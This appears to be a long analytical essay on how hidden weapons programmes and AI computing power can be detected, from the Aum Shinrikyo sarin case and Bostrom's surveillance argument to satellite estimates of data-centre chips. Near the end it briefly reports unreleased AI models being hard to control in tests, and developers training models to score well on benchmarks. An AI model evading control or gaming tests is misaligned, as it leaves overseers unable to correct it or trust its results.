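Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and Leighton used interviews with former members, some of them on death row, to study how the group had developed its weapons.

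There had been warnings for almost two years. In the summer of 1993, neighbours of an Aum building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell. Officials took a sample but did not discover that the group was spraying anthrax bacteria from the roof. Nobody fell ill, because the group had used a harmless vaccine strain, which scientists identified only years later. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that most writing on Aum neglects this failed programme.

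In June 1994 Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people at the time. The police first suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was among the victims, partly because he kept chemicals at home. Two weeks after the attack, people living near Aum's compound at Kamikuishiki, below Mount Fuji, complained of fumes. Police took soil samples there, and by November a laboratory had found traces left by sarin. Investigators were also following chemical purchases to companies that Aum controlled.

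The police therefore had good reason to connect Aum with sarin four months before the subway attack. But several regional forces were handling different parts of the case, and all were wary of acting against a legally recognised religion. After a newspaper reported the soil results on 1 January 1995, Aum stopped production, destroyed most of its sarin and built a shrine to disguise the plant. The police planned a raid for 22 March, but Aum learned that a raid was coming and attacked the subway on 20 March.

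Muir (1999), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, treats the case as a problem of controlling materials, sharing intelligence and policing. Satellites would have been little help, because from above the plant looked like just another building in a compound.

### What makes a programme visible

| | What a satellite could see | Unusual inputs | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
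| Soviet missile silos | Pits, roads and fences, over a year or more | Large missiles that needed test flights | Satellite photographs |
| Soviet biological programme | Ordinary-looking laboratories and drug factories | Few | An accident, then defectors |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | A large plant of unfamiliar design | Special equipment and a lot of electricity | Inspections after a war |
| Aum's sarin plant | One building in a compound | Chemicals bought through companies | An earlier attack, fumes and soil samples |

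A site's size and slow construction help analysts find it only if they recognise what the satellite has photographed. Analysts had learned from the Soviet test ranges what to look for in a missile base. They had no similar example for Tarmiya, and an example of a biological laboratory would have looked like hundreds of innocent buildings.

Scarce inputs can expose a programme whose buildings look ordinary. The OTA, a research office that served the US Congress, explained that making chemical weapons takes distinctive ingredients and leaves chemical traces, and that an army needs hundreds or thousands of tons of these weapons. A few kilograms of a biological agent could cause as many casualties and would be easy to hide. Coe and Vaynman similarly write that the plants that produce nuclear explosive material are large, few and slow, while turning the material into a bomb is a small job that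 a country can pass off as testing ordinary explosives.

How easily a weapons programme can be found depends just as much on how many countries or groups could be running it. In 1961 American analysts had to search only one country for ICBMs, whereas thousands of groups could have done what Aum did. The police had no reason to test the soil around Aum's sites until 1994.

### Watching small groups

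The commission that criticised the Iraq estimates also found, in *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response* (2005), that traditional ways of collecting intelligence "do not work well, or at all," against biological threats. The agencies had wrongly believed that Iraq had a biological programme and had missed how ambitious al-Qaeda's programme in Afghanistan was. The commission thought the agencies could have learned much about al-Qaeda's programme from public or government sources. It recommended working more closely with biologists and using regulation to gather information.

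Informants are most useful against large groups. If each member has a 1 percent chance of talking to the police in a given year, a group of 100 has a 63 percent chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but a group of three has only a 3 percent chance. The chance also depends on what happens to people who talk. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but its first senior defector did not reach the West until 17 years after Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

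Banks can report suspicious payments, which may expose a group that buys land and machinery, as Aum did. A cheap attack leaves much less to find. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The commission estimated that the anthrax could have cost less than $2,500 to make. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, controls on who could obtain anthrax would not have stopped him, because his job gave him access.

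Controls on a material work best when few people have a legitimate need for it, as with enriched uranium. Biology has a partial equivalent in synthetic DNA. Laboratories often order DNA from companies that make it to a requested sequence, and many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of dangerous microbes and check who the customer is. Because many projects need this DNA, screening orders can serve as a control, but it works only if every supplier does it.

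AI companies have a similar opportunity when people use their models over the internet. Each request goes to the company's computers, where automated filters can look for signs of weapons work or hacking. The company can refuse to answer, have staff review the account, close it or tell the police. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state were using its Claude models against about 30 organisations, and closed their accounts. The hackers had already broken into a few of their targets, so monitoring limited the damage without preventing it. Monitoring also means that a private company examines conversations people may have thought were private.

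Such monitoring does not cover openly released models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can copy them. People who run a copy on their own computers send no requests to the developer, so the developer cannot see that use, and it cannot withdraw the copy. Training a leading model takes a data centre large enough to photograph from orbit, but a small open model can run on a home computer.

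### A thousand false alarms for each plotter

A government might try to screen everyone instead of waiting for a lead. Suppose that 100 of a country's 100 million people are plotting a mass killing, and that a test of everyone's purchases, messages and travel identifies 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. The test would identify 99 plotters and wrongly flag about 100,000 other people.

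The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is therefore 99 ÷ (99 + 100,000), or about 0.1 percent. The police get about 1,000 false alarms for each plotter they catch, even though the test is right about almost everyone. For half of the flagged people to be plotters, the test would have to flag only about one innocent person in a million.

The test could still be useful. If an investigator could clear each person in a day, 100,000 checks would occupy about 450 investigators for a year. A rich country could afford that, but a positive result alone would not justify an arrest. Giving the people flagged a second test with the same error rates would leave about 98 plotters and 100 innocent people, provided its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. The mistakes probably would be related, because an innocent microbiologist flagged by one test is likely to be flagged by another.

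Starting with a smaller group helps more. Suppose 10,000 people have bought a controlled material, and ten of them are plotters. The same test would catch about ten plotters and flag about ten innocent people. Investigators of the Matsumoto attack narrowed their search this way when they followed the chemical purchases. But such a search would miss the other 90 plotters in the country, who did not buy the material.

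A false alarm also does more harm when it concerns a person. If a photograph interpreter mistook a barn for a missile site, later satellite images could correct the mistake without anyone on the ground noticing. After the sarin attack in Matsumoto, the man police wrongly suspected spent months under public suspicion while his wife lay in a coma.

### Bostrom's case for surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asks what would happen if mass killing became easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his thought experiments, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries.

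Bostrom argues that the usual remedies would fail in such a world. Governments could not withdraw materials that are already everywhere, and censorship would not stop others from rediscovering the idea. Some people would want to cause destruction even if they were certain to be caught. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide.

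Reducing the number of attackers would help less than it seems, because nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the answer lies between 1 and 10,000, and is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range. Halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. The chance of that is log 2 ÷ log 10,000, or about 7.5 percent, in line with Bostrom's guess of 5 to 10 percent.

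The remaining option is to stop attackers while they prepare. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He also argues that governments might have to build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, because it would take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

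False alarms would be less of a problem for this system than for a test that predicts who is dangerous, because an officer could look at what the person was doing. If the software wrongly flagged each of 8 billion people once every ten years, there would be about 2.2 million false alarms a day. Checking each one for five minutes would take roughly 23,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. Missed attackers would be a greater problem. A system that stopped 99 percent of 8,000 attackers would miss 80, and in Bostrom's worst cases a single attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe.

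He also expects frightened governments to consider cruder methods. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Relying on the test in the earlier example would mean jailing ten times as many innocent people per plotter.

Bostrom argues that some possible technologies would make mass surveillance necessary, but he does not say that governments should build the Panopticon. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He leaves open whether the benefits of such a system would outweigh the harms, and concedes that it could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control everyone's life.

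Some critics think these dangers outweigh the benefit. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes worldwide surveillance because it would make permanent totalitarian rule more likely. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, on the same forum, disputes that surveillance would even be necessary. For example, good enough vaccines and protective equipment might protect people from an engineered disease no matter who released it. They would not protect anyone from a homemade nuclear weapon, so this argument depends on which technology poses the threat.

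In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats the number of would-be destroyers as roughly fixed. Oppressive surveillance could radicalise people and create more of the attackers it was meant to stop. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese science fiction novel who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution. The example shows how this could happen but not how often it does. He would rather map possible technologies in advance so that governments could avoid the most dangerous ones.

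The Soviet biological programme is better evidence of the danger, because the state that ran it was already watching its citizens closely. The KGB's constant spying on the programme's scientists helped the government make anthrax in secret, though such surveillance might have caught a private group doing the same. Many of the scientists objected to the work, but they were afraid to quit and had no free press or independent legislature to tell.

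## Can AI data centres be counted like missile silos?

A large AI data centre uses as much electricity as a city, and its owner builds it in the open over a year or two. That makes it easier to spot than a biological laboratory, and more like a field of missile silos. But a silo holds at most one missile, so counting the silos gives the largest number of missiles that could be ready to fire from them. A data centre may hold a few thousand AI chips or several hundred thousand, and the roof hides them all.

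Compute means the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Chips differ widely in performance, so researchers often measure compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has the same peak performance as 100,000 H100s, whatever chips it contains. An analyst counting compute from orbit has to find the data centres and then estimate what is inside them.

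### What shows from above

The chips sit inside data halls, which are large buildings with flat, pale roofs and are easy to mistake for warehouses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that a building with only lorries and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. A data hall has electrical and cooling equipment beside it or on its roof.

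Power arrives at a substation, usually a grey concrete lot with transformers and thin steel frames. Rows of narrow boxes along the hall are usually diesel generators, which take over if the grid fails. Some sites also make their own electricity with gas turbines, which have round exhaust stacks.

Cooling equipment is the most useful feature. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the owner has to remove to keep the chips from overheating. Cooling towers are blocks with fans several feet across on top. Air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers with many smaller fans. Counting those fans takes images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, but 50 centimetres is enough for most of the other equipment.

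Data centres do not all look alike, and substations in China and the Gulf are often indoors. Huawei's largest data centre, in the Chinese province of Guizhou, resembles a European town with a clock tower and an arched bridge, according to The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026). The site is not secret, but an analyst looking for plain white boxes might overlook it, as American analysts once overlooked Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya.

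Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so satellites have many chances to photograph them, as they do with silos. Free images with ten-metre resolution can show the land being cleared. Sharper images taken before the roof goes on may show a hall's layout, from which an analyst could estimate how many rows of racks it will hold.

### From fans to chips

The research institute Epoch AI maintains a public database of large AI data centres. The database launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's H100-equivalents (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025).

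The search for a data centre usually starts with news reports, company announcements or other databases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, and scanned images of the county until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. American interpreters recognised Soviet missile bases in much the same way in 1961, by comparing them with the test ranges.

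The researchers then identify the cooling units, count them and measure their fans. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products estimates how much heat each unit can remove, given its type and size. For example, one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 15 MW per fan. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion.

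Two formulas lead from cooling to chips:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power needed per chip

IT power is the electricity used by the chips and by the servers and network equipment around them. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other things, such as power supplies and lighting. The whole site needs more than its IT power because it also has to run the cooling, so Epoch AI normally adds 20 percent at companies such as Google and Amazon, and 40 percent elsewhere.

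The second formula depends on the type of chip, which satellites cannot see. Sometimes the owner announces it. Otherwise the researchers infer it from the chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes one case in which they concluded that 110,000 Nvidia chips were running, partly because the site's gas turbines looked connected and partly because of Elon Musk's earlier posts. A government with something to hide would not make such public statements.

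Under the specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, but Epoch AI reports smaller errors in practice. It expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

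By 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. In late November it listed 96 sites, most of them American. According to Epoch AI, these sites could together draw 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

The coverage figure is based on estimates of how many AI chips companies have sold worldwide. Analysts can use these estimates to judge roughly how much AI compute is missing from the map. American analysts in 1961 had no such total for Soviet missiles, so they could not tell how many launchers were missing from their photographs.

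### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists published two case studies of what satellite images add to company statements. In October 2024 Khazna, an Emirati company, announced a 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and said it had broken ground. A satellite image taken the day before the announcement shows disturbed earth inside the site's perimeter, which supports the company's claim.

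On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and later images suggest that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised to open the site by September 2025, but its April statement gave December 2026 for the first phase alone, a date that fits the images much better.

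The other case was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Musk's company xAI. It has both cooling towers and chillers. Epoch's model estimated its power at roughly 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure is 300 MW. One of its three substations was about the same size as another that the local utility had described as 150 MW. The analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which matches the utility's May 2025 announcement.

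These were not blind tests, because the published figures were already available. The analyst had also worked on Epoch's database, so the report is not an independent check of the institute's method.

Photographs were more decisive when the task was to count objects in the open, which did not require estimating megawatts from fans. In 2024, officials offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs taken from a hired plane showed 35 by April 2025. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12.

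### How many chips is 200 to 500 megawatts?

An analyst can convert the Colossus power estimate into a number of chips by dividing it by the power used per chip. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives Nvidia's rating for a server with eight H100s as 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or nearly 1.3 kW per chip. Networking and other computing equipment bring this to just over 1.4 kW. At 1.4 kW per chip, 200 to 500 MW would run roughly 143,000 to 357,000 chips.

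That calculation leaves no power for cooling. Adding 40 percent for cooling and the rest of the building brings the figure to about 2 kW per chip and lowers the range to between 100,000 and 250,000 chips. The published figures for Colossus, 200,000 chips and 300 MW, imply 1.5 kW per chip with everything included. One likely reason for the difference is that servers rarely draw their full rated power.

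The top of the range for Colossus is two and a half times the bottom. The American estimate of September 1961, 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, had the same ratio. But those analysts were unsure whether they had found all the launchers, while the uncertainty about Colossus concerns a single building whose location is public.

If the American count of the 1,618 Soviet ICBM silos in SALT I had been as uncertain as the cooling estimate for Colossus, it would have ranged from about 1,080 to 2,700, and a freeze on silos would have been almost impossible to check.

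The AI and computing researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images cannot show the chips but can be used to independently confirm visible equipment and construction and to make broad estimates of capacity.

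The reply concedes much of the objection. Epoch's results since then suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power, at least for sites with visible cooling. They were right about chips, because analysts still have to learn the chip type from other sources.

### A test in China

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder test than Colossus because China is less open than the United States. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe a campus with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so they concluded that its buildings probably do not hold powerful AI chips. The remaining four buildings have cooling for an estimated 286 MW of IT power.

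The researchers also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were turning when the satellite took the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of the first building to June 2025 and has three in operation by August 2026. Parked cars were another sign that one of the three was running.

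The database lists these three buildings at 170 MW and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Both numbers rely on a report that about 76 percent of the racks in the wider Horinger area were in use. If every rack in the three buildings were full, the total would be about 107,000 H100-equivalents. A satellite image cannot show whether a rack is full, just as it cannot show whether a closed silo holds a missile.

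To identify the chips, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed a four-month delay between sale and installation. This gave about 105,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. They consider the result plausible because it would take up only 11 percent of the 910Cs sold. This check is weak because a much larger or smaller number would also have looked plausible.

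Their 90 percent confidence interval for the Horinger site runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a wider spread than the one for Colossus but still narrow enough to support their main conclusion. Even the top of the range is only about 13 percent of the roughly 1.1 million at Colossus 2, a newer site in Tennessee that now belongs to SpaceX.

The study is much less informative about China as a whole. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but a broad search can miss some. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger would be about 3 percent of the total. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), who sell a data product of their own, report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's total data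 centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

### More compute from the same power

Two data centres with the same cooling can differ greatly in compute because newer chips do more with each watt. Google's Omaha site has 237 MW of IT power and compute equal to about 199,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site's power will rise by two-thirds and its compute will be four and a half times as large.

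| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | about 480 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana, late 2026 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | about 790 | Epoch AI |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 237 MW | 199,000 | about 840 | Epoch AI |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | about 1,180 | Epoch AI |
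| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 395 MW | 904,000 | about 2,290 | Epoch AI |

New Carlisle uses more power than Colossus 2 but has about a quarter less compute. An analyst who ranked their compute from their cooling equipment would therefore get the order wrong.

Missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) caused a similar problem for analysts counting silos, but analysts could detect them from flight tests. A company can install new chips indoors without any comparable public test.

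Counts of compute also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record more than triples each year.

### Sites that satellites may miss

Listing announced data centres is easier than finding hidden ones. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even large ones may look too much like other buildings.

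Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is more optimistic about large sites. They judge that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. This threshold comes from one test of an image-recognition program, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Small sites have much the same cooling equipment as ordinary commercial buildings.

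False alarms are also a problem. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. If a program wrongly flagged one in a thousand as data centres, analysts would have 5,900 false alarms to check. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. Analysts could dismiss many of the false alarms with sharper images.

Small sites matter because developers can split a training run among many of them, with some loss of efficiency. Data centres that hold AI chips alongside ordinary servers cause a different problem. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites are unlikely to tell AI data centres from others. Horinger shows that dense cooling can be a sign of AI use, but it doesn't clearly separate the two types when one building serves both purposes.

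A factory converted into a data centre would already have large power lines, so they would not look suspicious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure that none had become a data centre. The list of very large sites to check would be short. Parshall counts about fifty American industrial sites that use 150 MW or more on average, all in well-documented industries such as steel and oil refining.

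Building underground would hide the halls, but the builders would still have to dispose of the earth, bring in power and release the heat. Governments already have ways of detecting underground construction. They could also look for the heat with infrared sensors, which Wasil and colleagues (2024) considered particularly promising in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres, but the Federation leaves testing such images on data centres to future research.

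Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government or company tried seriously to hide data centres, nobody could rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. A site at the top of that range would have less than a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2, but it would have matched the world's leading data centres in mid-2024.

### Sales records and electricity meters

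Analysts can use sales records to count AI chips without finding the data centres that house them. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so analysts can start from those companies' output and work towards the buyers. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* explains that Epoch AI's sales figures come from financial reports and analysts' estimates.

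With those figures, Koopmanschap and Barten can attribute about 78 percent of the world's AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That number limits the size of the largest possible hidden site, but only loosely, since a million H100s would nearly equal Colossus 2. Satellites should find a site that large because it would need so much power and cooling, so combining chip accounting with satellite imagery rules out more than either method does alone.

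The limit also assumes that known owners keep their chips where they say they do. A company that bought 50,000 chips openly could install them in an undeclared building. Companies can also use chips they don't own. ChinaTalk's total includes computers that Chinese companies rent over the internet, as well as smuggled chips. Its 90 percent range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents.

Electricity records could help identify sites too small for satellites to pick out. Most businesses use more power when they are open, but an AI data centre training a model runs day and night. Analysts can measure how steady a site's power use is with the load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. It is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a computer that runs constantly. Parshall found that only 6 of 796 measured buildings averaging 50 kW or more had a typical monthly load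 factor above 0.9.

The United States has roughly 492,000 commercial buildings of that size. A national model of the building stock suggests that only about eight of them would need a closer look. Extrapolating from the sample would give about 3,700, but it was a convenience sample. Inspectors could manage either number, though the search would miss a small data centre that shared a meter with a much larger user.

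Utilities have found hidden users of electricity before. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at up to 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded. A large difference meant that somebody was stealing power. The utility eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

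BC Hydro could do this because it owned the network and wanted to catch the thieves. A government could use the same method to look for secret data centres on its own territory. But it could not read a rival's meters without permission or espionage, and a state hiding a data centre could supply false records.

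## Does counting chips reveal what an AI system can do?

Suppose satellites, sales records and electricity meters gave an exact count of a rival's AI chips. The count would put an upper limit on how large a model the rival could have trained. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days would complete about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. But the owner might have used the chips to answer customers' questions during those 90 days instead, and the building would have looked much the same from above.

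### One building, many uses

Training sets a model's weights, and inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write software. The same chips can do either, and a company can switch between them without any outdoor work that a satellite could see. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference.

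Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than for the final training runs that produced its models. Epoch AI found the same pattern at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Such a company could attempt a much larger training run without buying more chips by postponing all its other research. If final runs normally took a fifth of its research computing, the next one could be five times as large.

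The leading AI developers may not be using most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

The owner's name also doesn't show who is using a site. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI business. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that even after a perfect analysis of a data centre "we may still be in the dark about who uses it", because companies sometimes keep rental deals secret. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run other developers' models for customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the developer may not control the chips running its models and so may be unable to switch those chips to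 research. An analyst who counted them as the developer's would overstate what it could train.

### Better software on the same chips

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and satellite images would not show these gains. If software efficiency triples every year, then after two years an unchanged cluster can train a model that would have needed nine times as many chips at the start (3 × 3), though this does not make the model nine times as capable.

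Nobody has a good estimate of how fast efficiency improves. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, the researcher Anson Ho guesses that it improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. Epoch AI describes the newsletter as its author's opinion, and Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and they change their methods faster than researchers can collect data on them.

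Other estimates are just as far apart. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly later models match an existing one with less compute. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development.)

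| Improvement per year | Unchanged cluster after two years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | Low end of Ho's range |
| 2.7× | 7× | Halving every 8.4 months |
| 3× | 9× | The example above |
| 10× | 100× | Ho's best guess |
| 50× | 2,500× | High end of Ho's range |
| 60× | 3,600× | MIRI |

Therefore, even an analyst who knew the exact number of chips would be uncertain by a factor of several hundred about what those chips could do after two years of software progress.

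Ho himself finds a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency hard to explain. It would mean that developers became a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, though the two models' designs are not very different. He thinks better training data accounts for much of the gain.

Some innovations also help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older one. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If this pattern holds for much larger runs, a company needs many chips to get the full benefit of better software, and an outsider can learn more from counting chips than the table suggests. But the experiments were tiny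 by current standards, so the paper's estimates for larger runs rely on a long extrapolation.

Running models is becoming more efficient too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of its chips grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents per unit of compute therefore grew nearly 1.8-fold.

### Copying a model

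A government that stole the plans for an ICBM in 1960 would still have needed years of factory work and silo digging, which satellites could photograph, whereas one that copies an AI model's weights has the finished product. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

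A rival often doesn't need to steal a model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best openly released models only four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026. A rival can also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. In an early example, the smaller model kept 97 percent of the larger one's capabilities and took about 3 percent as much compute to train.

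A chip count is a better guide to how widely a country can use a model than to how good the model is. A country that obtains a copy of a model still needs chips to run it. If each copy occupies 100 chips, a country with 100,000 chips can run 1,000 copies and a country with a million can run 10,000. For this reason Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, thinks China's shortage of compute might keep it behind even if it had the same models as the United States.

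### What other evidence is there?

Anyone can test a released model on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. Epoch AI combines many of them into one index. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Developers can train a model to do well on such tests without making it equally good at real work. Ho thinks this inflates the apparent rate of progress only a little.

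Developers also publish their own test results, and some governments have asked for more. A 2023 order by President Joe Biden required American companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It did not specify which tests they had to run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Outside testers can examine only the models a developer gives them, and their results can go out of date. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that further training and better tools can make a model considerably more capable after the tests, in ways its developers do not foresee.

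None of this covers models that outsiders have never seen. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios news article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than those they sold. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that these models were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought the companies could fix this, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

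Her sources were anonymous, and people who want training to stop have a reason to stress the danger. But some evidence of the models' power is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Before that announcement, an analyst could have measured every cooling tower at Anthropic's data centres without suspecting that the company had such a model.

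Governments can try to learn more through espionage, with mixed results. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, according to a Cipher Brief report quoted in Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The United States detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 more easily, because aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive particles from the explosion. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that a breakthrough in AI is unlikely to produce similar airborne evidence.

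### Could there be an AI gap?

Agencies with money at stake made the forecast that led to the missile gap, and nobody could check it. Claims about the American lead over China in AI have some of the same features. A company that wants faster permits or lighter regulation has reason to emphasise that China is close behind, while an official defending limits on chip exports has reason to say they are holding China back.

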